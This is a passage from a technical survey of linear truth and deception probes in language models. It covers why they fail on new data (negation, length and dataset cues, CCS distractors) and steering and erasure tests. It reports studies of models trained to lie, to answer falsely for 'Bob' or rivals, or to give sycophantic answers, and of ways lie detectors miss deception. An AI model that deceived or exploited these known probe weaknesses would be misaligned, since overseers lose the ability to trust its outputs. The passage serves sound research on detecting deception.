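Reading a later layer is not always enough, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last eight of LLaMA-30B's 60 layers. The model may also matter, because Bao and colleagues found much better transfer to negated statements in a newer, larger model.

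Bürger and colleagues also built a classifier that fits the two directions separately, using simple affirmative and negated statements. They tested it on 52 scenarios, more realistic than those statements, in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produced lies. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, the classifier was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The summary's discussion also includes the caveat that $t_G$ may itself be a combination of features that would not vary together in other kinds of text.

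### Statements that take several steps to check

Some failures that seem to come from a spurious feature have another cause. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did well on new sums of that kind, much worse on sums with two operations, and worse still on sums with three. Probes trained on sums with two operations still had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three.

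The researchers found a similar limit when statements required counting cities. Even when probes were trained and tested on lists of the same length, AUROC fell from about 1.0 to 0.8 as the lists grew from two cities to three, and hardly fell further with four or five. If statement length were the main obstacle, we would expect a steadier decline, so the need to count is a better explanation.

To help distinguish these cases, the developer can use a small labelled sample from the target to compare the transferred probe with a new probe trained on the target.

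| Transferred probe's AUROC | New probe's AUROC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | High | The transferred probe follows a cue that has reversed |
| Near 0.5 | High | The answer is readable, but along a different direction |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | A linear probe cannot read the answer at that layer |

Better source data may help in the first two cases. In the third, a different layer or a prompt that makes the model work out the answer is more likely to help.

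### Prominent features in contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), one of the methods in GENIES, is designed to avoid misleading labels by using no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that truth follows logical rules that few other features in a model follow. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

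For each question $i$, they created one text $x_i^+$ that answers "Yes" and another $x_i^-$ that answers "No". They subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the answer words themselves would not separate the two groups. They then trained a linear probe, whose output $p(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

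The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations evidently held information about the right answers that the output did not use.

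However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimise the loss by following any yes-or-no feature of the questions, so the loss does not single out truth. Let $h(q)$ be 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest, and set $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes by showing that, for any probe and any yes-or-no feature, another probe predicts the feature and has the same loss, using a corrected, symmetrical version of the loss.

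These theorems don't show whether training would find such a probe, or whether a linear probe could express it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant features to film reviews and trained probes on the activations of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. When they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy at predicting whether the review was positive fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the final word perfectly. Probes that differed only in their random starting weights learned different features.

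The result is surprising because the same word appears in both texts of a pair. To satisfy the loss, the probe must score "positive" above "negative" before "Banana" and below it before "Shed". A linear probe can do this only if the activations contain a direction along which the effect of the answer depends on the final word. The polarity direction $t_P$ is similar because the effect of truth along it depends on whether the statement contains "not".

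A more realistic distraction had the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues described Alice as an expert, then inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the researchers described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion on the questions those views affected.

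Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS could also track negation instead of truth. When they trained it on statements paired with their negations, its loss was close to zero, but it was only 50% to 57% accurate. At one layer, the average output was 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones, whether or not they were true. These probes had a hidden layer, which probably made the failure easier, because a linear probe gives both groups the same average score before applying $\sigma$ once each group's average activation has been subtracted.

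*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes to reduce this kind of distraction by grouping similar activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. When labels are available, using them is simpler. A word inserted at random is unrelated to the label, so following it doesn't help a supervised probe predict the label. But if Alice were usually right in the source data, her opinion would be a spurious feature for a supervised probe too.

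### Typos, rewording and context

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version. A fall in AUROC therefore means that true and false statements have become harder to separate in the activations, not that a probe learned a cue from the original wording.

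On the original simple statements, AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.96. It fell as the altered text became less predictable to the model, and the decline was about four times as steep on MMLU exam questions. The decline also appeared on the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly, so a lack of factual knowledge doesn't explain it. Some alterations may have damaged the meaning, since heavy typos can make a statement unreadable and machine translation makes mistakes. Even so, the results narrow the claim that a truth direction exists, because the direction may be clear only for text that resembles the pretraining data.

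The model's direct judgements of whether statements were true deteriorated faster than either type of probe. A probe might therefore do better on oddly worded text simply because the activations lose less information than the output. Haller and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned judge, so this remains a possibility.

A probe that transfers well between datasets can still fail when questions are reworded. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers, then trained a probe to distinguish the two copies' activations. For four of five models, the probe's AUROC was almost the same on MMLU as on TruthfulQA, the source dataset. On paraphrased versions of the TruthfulQA questions, it fell to near chance.

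Zolfaghari's study also shows a risk of comparing activations from two networks. LoRA training left a trace that a probe could detect with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, whatever the training data contained. Zolfaghari found that this trace was largely separate from the signal for wrong answers. Taking the positive and negative examples from the same network is still safer, because a probe then cannot succeed by detecting which network produced them.

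The position of a statement can also matter. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer conversations where the lie came earlier. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that truth directions for statements with and without added context were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones. This is another reason to avoid reading a probe too early in the network.

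### Artefacts of the dataset

Sometimes the spurious cue comes from how researchers combined their data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined RAGTruth, a dataset for detecting answers that go beyond the documents a model was given. The dataset mixes three tasks. Annotators marked 86% of Llama-2-7B's answers as hallucinated for turning structured data into text, 52% for question answering and 46% for summarization.

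Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every answer to the structured-data task and no others. The table compares this rule with detectors that read the model's internal states.

| Detector | AUROC on all of RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Rule based on the task | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA, the type of probe that Levinstein and Herrmann tested | 0.70 |
| SEP, another probe | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP, reading single tokens | 0.73 |
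| ReDeEP, reading chunks of text | 0.75 |

A probe that detects only the task can produce such a score. Suppose each of two tasks has 100 answers, of which 90 are hallucinated in the first task and 50 in the second. A rule that flags every answer to the first task catches 90 of the 140 hallucinated answers and leaves 50 of the 60 sound ones unflagged. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two rates, here $(0.64 + 0.83)/2 \approx 0.74$. Within either task, the rule gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

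When Dubanowska and colleagues scored the tasks separately, the token version of ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data. They also trained a probe to recognise the structured-data prompts, which contain JSON, and it identified them perfectly. This result alone shows only that the JSON cue is easy to read from the activations, but combined with the separate task scores it is strong evidence that the detectors used the cue.

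Their own logistic regression on the activations did better than ReDeEP, with an AUROC of 0.80 overall and 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. Since it beat chance within each task, it had found some signal besides the task. But when they applied it to SQuAD, a different dataset, its AUROC was only 0.51. Probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56. This second result is less informative because those probes reached only 0.56 to 0.60 on the tasks they were trained on, so their scores had little room to fall.

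Before training a probe, a developer can check for spurious features by trying to predict the labels from task, source, length and format alone. If these predictions are accurate, the developer can balance the labels within groups defined by those features and report results for each group.

Balancing the probe's data may not help if the language model itself has learned a false association. The probe might then accurately reflect what the model represents as true, but the model would be wrong. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) controls the strength of spurious correlations in a model's training data and finds that these correlations cause confident errors that internal probes and other detectors miss.

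### Probes for deception

Researchers often create examples of deception by telling a model to lie. The deceptive examples then differ from the honest ones in instruction and topic as well as in whether the model deceives anyone. A probe that detects the instruction or the topic will score very well on such data. To separate these features, the test set should also include honest text about fraud, true answers given despite an instruction to lie, and lies that no one asked for.

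*Did you lie*, a study of lie detectors, trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they still held the true belief. When a prompt told the model to lie, detectors were more accurate on more capable models. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities was much less accurate on the models trained to lie. We would expect this drop if the detectors relied partly on the instruction in the prompt. But training may also have changed how the models represent a lie, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the detectors relied on the instruction.

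Reversals are also common in this area. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, a report on a lie-detection contest, each of the five linear probes tested was significantly reversed on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

A probe can also miss deception while classifying true and false statements correctly. Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A perfect truth probe should not flag those statements. Fixing this requires a different label, because removing spurious features from the source data would not change what the probe is meant to detect.

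### Repairs that do not require naming the cue

Negated examples and balanced tasks help when the developer suspects a specific cue. Training on many datasets can help with cues the developer does not suspect, as it did for Liu and colleagues' logistic probe.

Another approach is to restrict the probe's input. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* does this with principal components, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. If the columns of $V$ are the chosen components, the probe receives only $V^\top h$ and can't use a cue that lies outside them. In the negation example, keeping a component close to $t_G$ and dropping one close to $t_P$ would prevent the reversal.

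The difficulty is choosing the components without target labels. The researchers showed a language model the examples at both ends of each component and asked whether they suggested a form of deception that would transfer. They then trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the components with the highest ratings. They measured the benefit as

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{projected} - \text{baseline}}{\text{oracle} - \text{baseline}},$$

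where the baseline is an ordinary probe and the oracle is a probe trained on the target. The method closed 78% of the gap on Insider Trading Report and 25% on Sandbagging. With a baseline of 0.60 and an oracle of 0.90, for example, those results would mean scores of 0.83 and 0.68.

The components that the source probe weighted most heavily appeared to encode surface features of the source data, while the ones that transferred seemed more abstract. This supports the view that useful general directions can exist when an ordinary probe does not find them. But a language model interpreted the components from a few extreme examples, and the much smaller gain on Sandbagging suggests that this method does not always identify the right ones.

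A developer can also change the text the model reads. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts and tested them on datasets left out of training. After each user's message, they added an instruction to begin the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. Average AUROC rose by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. AUROC rose in 22 of the 27 model-dataset pairs.

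The instruction still produced gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points when David and Fomin replaced "malicious" and "benign" with the meaningless labels "A" and "B", so it may not work by making the model represent harmfulness more clearly. They attribute the gains to the request to classify rather than the concept it names, and do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness. Part of the gain comes from adding any text at all. The classification instructions beat a neutral instruction to read the message carefully in 38 of 52 comparisons, with a median gain on Llama of 1.8 points.

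*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found a larger effect when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to simple city facts without this instruction, but had a mean AUROC of 0.96 with it. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not have this effect.

| Repair | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a few negated statements | Levinstein and Herrmann, negated science facts | 37–41% accuracy | 53–60% accuracy |
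| Fit truth and polarity separately | Bürger and colleagues, realistic lies | 79% accuracy, logistic regression | 95% accuracy |
| Train on 14 tasks instead of TruthfulQA alone | Liu and colleagues, eight other datasets | 54% accuracy | 69% accuracy |
| Keep only selected components | *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, two deception datasets | 0% of the gap closed | 78% and 25% closed |
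| Add a classification instruction | David and Fomin, unfamiliar malicious prompts | No instruction | 0.6 to 3.8 points higher AUROC |

### Reversing the cue while holding the label fixed

Suppose a reward probe transfers better than a fine-tuned model, and the better responses in the source data were usually longer. To measure how much each judge relies on length, a developer can write four answers to every test question. For the capital of Australia, they might be:

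| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Canberra. | Thank you for asking. The answer to your question is Canberra. |
| Wrong | Sydney. | Thank you for asking. The answer to your question is Sydney. |

The extra words are the same in both long answers, so they change the length without affecting correctness. Let $s_{CL}$ be a judge's average score for correct long answers, $s_{WS}$ its average for wrong short ones, and so on. The effects of correctness and length on the score are

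$$E_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac12\big[(s_{CL} - s_{WL}) + (s_{CS} - s_{WS})\big], \qquad E_{\text{length}} = \tfrac12\big[(s_{CL} - s_{CS}) + (s_{WL} - s_{WS})\big].$$

When the correct answer is long and the wrong one short, as in the source data, the correct answer scores $E_{\text{correct}} + E_{\text{length}}$ higher on average. When the lengths are reversed, it scores $E_{\text{correct}} - E_{\text{length}}$ higher on average. The table shows three hypothetical judges whose score differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.

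| Judge | Effect of correctness | Effect of length | Accuracy, correct answer longer | Accuracy, correct answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 96% | 89% |
| B | 1.8 | 2.2 | 98% | 42% |
| C | 0.4 | 4.0 | 99% | 4% |

On pairs like those in the source data, the judges are almost equally accurate, and the one that relies most on length is slightly ahead. Their accuracies differ much more when the lengths are reversed. If B were the probe and C the fine-tuned model, the probe would be 38 points more accurate but still worse than guessing. This result would support the head claim but not the recovery claim. If A were the probe, the result would support both claims, at least for this cue.

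With 400 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is precise enough to distinguish these judges. The developer should also test an edit that keeps the length the same, such as reordering the words, because Haller and colleagues' results suggest that unusual wording can itself weaken the truth signal. If accuracy falls as much after that edit as after the change in length, length is probably not the cause.

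The same design works for negation, an expert's opinion or an instruction to lie, but it can only rule out cues that someone thought to reverse. Levinstein and Herrmann list several cues that are hard to separate from truth, including "true and commonly believed". Testing for that cue requires true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept, with labels the developer can trust.

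## Testing whether the output depends on the direction

The stricter reading of the existence claim requires the model to use its truth direction, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether it does. The head claim raises a separate problem, because a fine-tuned model may use the same direction as the probe and still make mistakes on the target for other reasons.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

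Marks and Tegmark tested their truth directions by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to see whether its output changes. They gave Llama-2 models a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement and the words "This statement is:".

To find which activations affected the output, they ran a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The model's output moved towards TRUE when they replaced the activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement or at the end of the prompt. They steered at the end of the statement because the activations there seemed to summarise it.

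Their test statements were translations of Spanish words, a subject missing from the probes' training data. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own measure, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. If $D$ is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the effect on false statements is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D^-_{\text{steered}} - D^-}{D^+ - D^-},$$

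where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the averages for true and false statements without steering. For example, if $D^+ = 0.8$, $D^- = -0.6$ and steering raises the second figure to 0.5, the effect is $1.1/1.4 \approx 0.79$. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real true ones. To go from true to false, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the direction instead.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
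|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

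A direction fitted to statements about cities can change how a model labels translations, which is good evidence that the model uses something the two subjects share. But a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much its direction changes the model's output. The logistic and mass-mean probes classified the translations about equally well, yet the mass-mean directions had much larger effects in the 13B model. Adding "smaller than" comparisons to the probes' training data made them more accurate on translations but made steering the 13B model less effective.

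The last row weakens the case that the shared feature is truth. Steering with a direction fitted only to probable and improbable text, not to true and false statements, made the model label many false statements TRUE. True statements in these translations are nearly always more probable than false ones, so a model that relied partly on probability would respond similarly. Negated translations would be a better test because true ones tend to be improbable, but Marks and Tegmark steered only on affirmative translations.

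The experiment also asks the model directly whether a statement is true. A reward model's prompt contains no such question, so the reward model could have a direction with an effect of 1 on this test but not use that direction to score responses.

### Why the best probe may be a poor direction for steering

Suppose a network has two activations, $y + n$ and $n$, where $y$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $n$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The probe $(1, -1)$ subtracts the noise and is always right. The mass-mean direction, $(2, 0)$, leaves the noise in and has an AUROC of 0.92.

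When a statement changes from false to true, only the first activation changes. Steering along $(1, -1)$ also lowers the second, which has nothing to do with truth. If later layers respond only to the part of a push along the mass-mean direction, a push along $(1, -1)$ has 71% of the effect of an equally large push along $(1, 0)$. But if later layers subtract the noise as the probe does, $(1, -1)$ steers better. We can't tell from the probe's accuracy which direction steers better.

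Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a series of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the mass-mean direction, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix within the classes and $I$ the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for noise, and a very large one gives back the mass-mean direction. Stronger steering changes more than the intended concept, so they compared all directions at the same side effect, which they measured by how much steering changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

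The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mass-mean direction. But the best probe was worse at steering truthfulness, changing the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one by only 21% to 64% as much as the mass-mean direction did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mass-mean direction, though some directions between the two steered better than either. In 59 of 60 cases, over ten layers in each model, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mass-mean direction as the best probes were.

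If a logistic probe fails to steer, a developer should repeat the test with the mass-mean direction from the same data before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept. That direction can fail too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-2-2B's activations perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Adding the mass-mean direction made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The researchers think this direction captured differences in how the prompts were built. The perfect separation is weak evidence of a concept, because there were only 50 questions of each kind and more than 2,000 activations for each question.

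### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared the steering effects of the general and domain-specific directions from their stratified INLP procedure. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions from a dataset called SimpleQA. For each question they paired the correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed

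$$\log P(a^+) - \log P(a^-).$$

Most of the 14 domain-specific directions increased this difference, with a mean change of $+0.05$. The general direction reduced it by 0.07 on average. Both effects are small. A change of $+0.05$ multiplies the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by $e^{0.05} \approx 1.05$, and a change of $-0.07$ multiplies them by about 0.93.

Steering also had almost no effect when the model already favoured the wrong answer, which is where it would have been most useful. When the model was very confident of the right answer, the domain-specific directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted about 0.11. The directions that helped worked mainly by making wrong answers less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it increased the wrong answer's probability more.

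Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, because its training data include sycophantic lies, while SimpleQA tests only facts. Alternatively, they suggest, the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific directions, and perhaps only those directions influence the output. The second explanation isn't enough by itself. If every direction in the sum helped, a small push along the sum should help too, so at least one of them must do harm. The sycophancy direction is a plausible candidate because, on its own, it reduced the difference even more than the general direction did.

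A direction like this could still be useful for detection, because a probe can add up features that no later layer combines. Detection may be all a developer needs from a reward probe. But the probe would then work because its training labels were varied, and the model wouldn't have a single concept of truth in the stricter sense.

The experiment doesn't rule out a general direction that the model uses. Ying and colleagues found their directions by logistic regression, which often gives poor steering directions. They steered with every direction at the same strength, rather than adjusting the strengths to equalize side effects. They also steered at only one layer. Information can reach the output by more than one route, so steering at one layer may have little effect even when the model uses the concept.

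Steering with a random direction is a useful check on small effects like these. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. This corrected 3% to 11% of the wrong answers to questions that the model had sometimes answered correctly when asked again. A random direction with the same side effect corrected 6% to 9% of them, so steering in any direction may be enough to change an answer that was nearly tied with another.

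### Truth inside models trained to answer falsely

To test the head claim, we need to know what happens inside a fine-tuned model when its output is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model accepts a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit is one too high. They trained 96 such models, using eight pretrained networks and 12 datasets.

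They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured what share of the AUROC gap between untruthful behaviour (the floor) and truthful behaviour (the ceiling) a probe recovers.

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts. Both probes read the last layer and are scored against the truth. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones.

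| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on answer pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Mass-mean on answer pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Mass-mean | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |

The probes on answer pairs use the prompt twice, once followed by each possible answer. In the hardest test, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The network evidently still represented the right answer in contexts where training had taught it to give a wrong one. This was also true after full fine-tuning, when the same probe recovered 69% of the gap between floor and ceiling, compared with 76% after LoRA on the same set of models.

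The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose AUROC on the source data exceeded chance by at least 95% as much as the best layer's did. This rule needs no target labels. An output head has to read the last layer, so a probe could have an advantage simply because it reads an earlier one.

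They also reflected the activations across the midpoint of each probe's direction, so that a high score became an equally low one:

$$h' = h - 2\,\big(w^\top(h - \mu)\big)\,w.$$

Here $w$ has length 1 and $\mu$ is the average activation. Mass-mean directions changed the output far more than logistic ones. But the effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where mass-mean probes transferred best. Although the truth signal is easy to read in those layers, the reflection gives only limited evidence that the output depends on it.

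Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found a sharper version of the same pattern. The prompt stated a secret value, 0 or 1, and reinforcement learning rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for telling allies the value and rivals the opposite. The trained model gave rivals the false value on every test question. At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while one trained on both had an AUROC of 1.000. At earlier layers, the ally-trained probe also reached 1.000. In conversations with allies, the true value and the rewarded output are always the same, so the labels can't determine which one the probe learns. Since the prompt states the value, the probes may just be reading a copy of it, which is much easier than judging whether an answer is true.

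These results show that a model can represent a concept and still give a wrong output. They are weaker evidence about why an ordinary reward model fails. Both studies deliberately rewarded false answers, but they also trained the model on contexts that required correct ones, which encouraged it to retain a representation of truth. A judge trained on one narrow source may have had neither kind of training. Its labels are correct, but if a cue such as length predicts them perfectly, the judge can learn to match them without representing truth.

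### The same direction before and after fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by applying the linear boundaries they had fitted to the original Llama-2-7B-chat, unchanged, to the activations of the fine-tuned model. Both the probes and the fine-tuned model had learned from the same 14 tasks, and the test covered three others.

| Judge | Accuracy on the three other tasks |
|---|---|
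| Logistic probe on the original model | 69.2% |
| Same probe on the fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| Mass-mean probe on the original model | 70.5% |
| Same probe on the fine-tuned model | 74.5% |
| Fine-tuned model's own output | 77.7% |

Both probes were fitted before fine-tuning and became more accurate after it, with the better one coming within 2.5 points of the fine-tuned model. Their accuracy should have fallen if fine-tuning had distorted the features. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made correct and incorrect texts easier to separate along a line. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a direction that the original network already had, which is hard to reconcile with a fine-tuned model that ignores the general direction and relies on cues.

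Jayabahu's results suggest another reading, in which the probes detect the fine-tuned model's verdict. The probes take their input from the last token, where the model may already be preparing to output "correct" or "wrong". That verdict is right 78% of the time, whatever the model based it on. We could distinguish the two readings by checking how the probes score the examples that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. If they repeat its errors, they are probably detecting the verdict. The average accuracies don't settle this, because two classifiers with accuracies of 77.7% and 75.2% could agree on anywhere from 53% to 97% of the examples.

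The comparison also uses the varied training data, and with that data fine-tuning beat the probes. Liu and colleagues did not report the same test for the model trained only on TruthfulQA, which is the case the head claim is mainly about. They also left causal tests for later work.

Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested many more models in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on the new labels for some places, without mentioning continents, and tested it on the rest. A model trained to label Paris "crab" can label Munich correctly only by using what it learned about the two cities before fine-tuning.

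Before fine-tuning, they also measured how well a linear probe could read each relation's original answers from the model's activations. In all 11 models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, the correlation between this accuracy and generalisation after fine-tuning was 0.87 to 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 when they controlled for how well the model could recall the original answers, the number of answers and training examples, and how often the subjects occurred in a large collection of pretraining text. Recall was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74.

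The fine-tuned model's mistakes also matched the probe's top answers more often than they did after shuffling. If the model gave Munich the label for Asia, Mehri and Schütze checked whether Asia was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers for Munich. They attributed 21.5% of the errors to the probe's top three, compared with 8.8% after shuffling the wrong answers, and divided the credit when several explanations fitted. The figures for the original model's own top three answers were 11.5% and 7.3%.

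So fine-tuning seems to build on the same linearly readable structure that a probe uses. If that holds for truth, a clear truth direction should help both judges transfer, and its presence alone can't explain why only the probe does. But the result is a correlation, and it concerns facts about places, people and companies. The test examples came from the same relation as the training examples and differed only in prompt wording. No cue predicted the label in training and then failed in the test. Length is also easy to read from activations, and fine-tuning may build on it just as readily.

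### Post-training and sycophantic lies

Training a pretrained model for chat seems to reduce how well probes transfer between some kinds of truth. In the pretrained versions of Llama-8B and Llama-70B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B model. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help to explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test this by reversing the change. In two Qwen models, the same shift appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights, so it may depend partly on how they fitted the probes.

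This gives some support to a limited version of the head claim. Fine-tuning can change how kinds of truth are related in a network, and a judge built on that network may then treat agreement with the user as unrelated to factual error. But the same change also makes a frozen probe transfer less well if the probe reads the chat model, as most of the probes in the earlier comparisons did, so it favours probes over output heads only if fine-tuning the judge causes a further shift. The joint probe's success on the chat version of Llama-70B also shows that the information was still in that model.

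On balance, this evidence counts against the idea that fine-tuned models usually lose the concept, and gives some reason to think they build on it. A model could still represent truth but score responses by something else. The lie detectors of Hopkins and colleagues, which transferred mainly between similar-looking conversations, could be an example.

### Erasing the concept and the cue

The most direct test of the head claim is to remove the concept from a fine-tuned model's activations, measure how much its target accuracy falls, and repeat this for the suspected cue. Removing a unit direction $v$ works as in stratified INLP, except that it sets every example's value along $v$ to $v^\top\mu$ instead of zero, where $\mu$ is the average activation.

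The discussion of simpler causes gave a two-feature example in which a reliable cue reverses on the target data. To illustrate what to expect, the table gives the target accuracy of three possible output heads in that example.

| Weights on concept and cue | Nothing erased | Concept erased | Cue erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 15 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 84% |
| 1 and 0.6 | 74% | 0.1% | 84% |
| 1 and 0 | 84% | 50% | 84% |

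The first output head matches the head claim. Erasing the concept barely lowers its accuracy, while erasing the cue raises it by 83 points. The second head uses both the concept and the cue, so it would be wrong to claim that it relies on cues "instead". The third uses only the concept, so its accuracy falls to chance when the concept is erased and stays the same when the cue is erased. If neither erasure changes a real model's accuracy, then either the model relies on something else or the erasure was incomplete.

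The directions must be fitted on balanced data. In the source data, the cue correlates with the label, so a direction fitted there would mix the concept with the cue, and erasing it would remove both. The four-answer design from the length test avoids this problem. Applying its two formulas to average activations instead of average scores gives a concept direction and a cue direction. These may still overlap in a real network, so after erasing one, the developer should check that a new probe can still detect the other.

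Later layers may also restore the erased information by copying it from other tokens or computing it again. The developer should therefore erase it at every token and at every layer from the chosen one onwards, fitting a new direction at each layer. A new probe trained on the last layer should then perform at chance. Erasing random directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the concept direction shows how much accuracy the model loses from a disturbance of that size alone.

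The developer can apply the same two erasures to the frozen network that the probe reads. If the probe's lead depends on the concept, erasing the concept should eliminate that lead, while erasing the cue should not.

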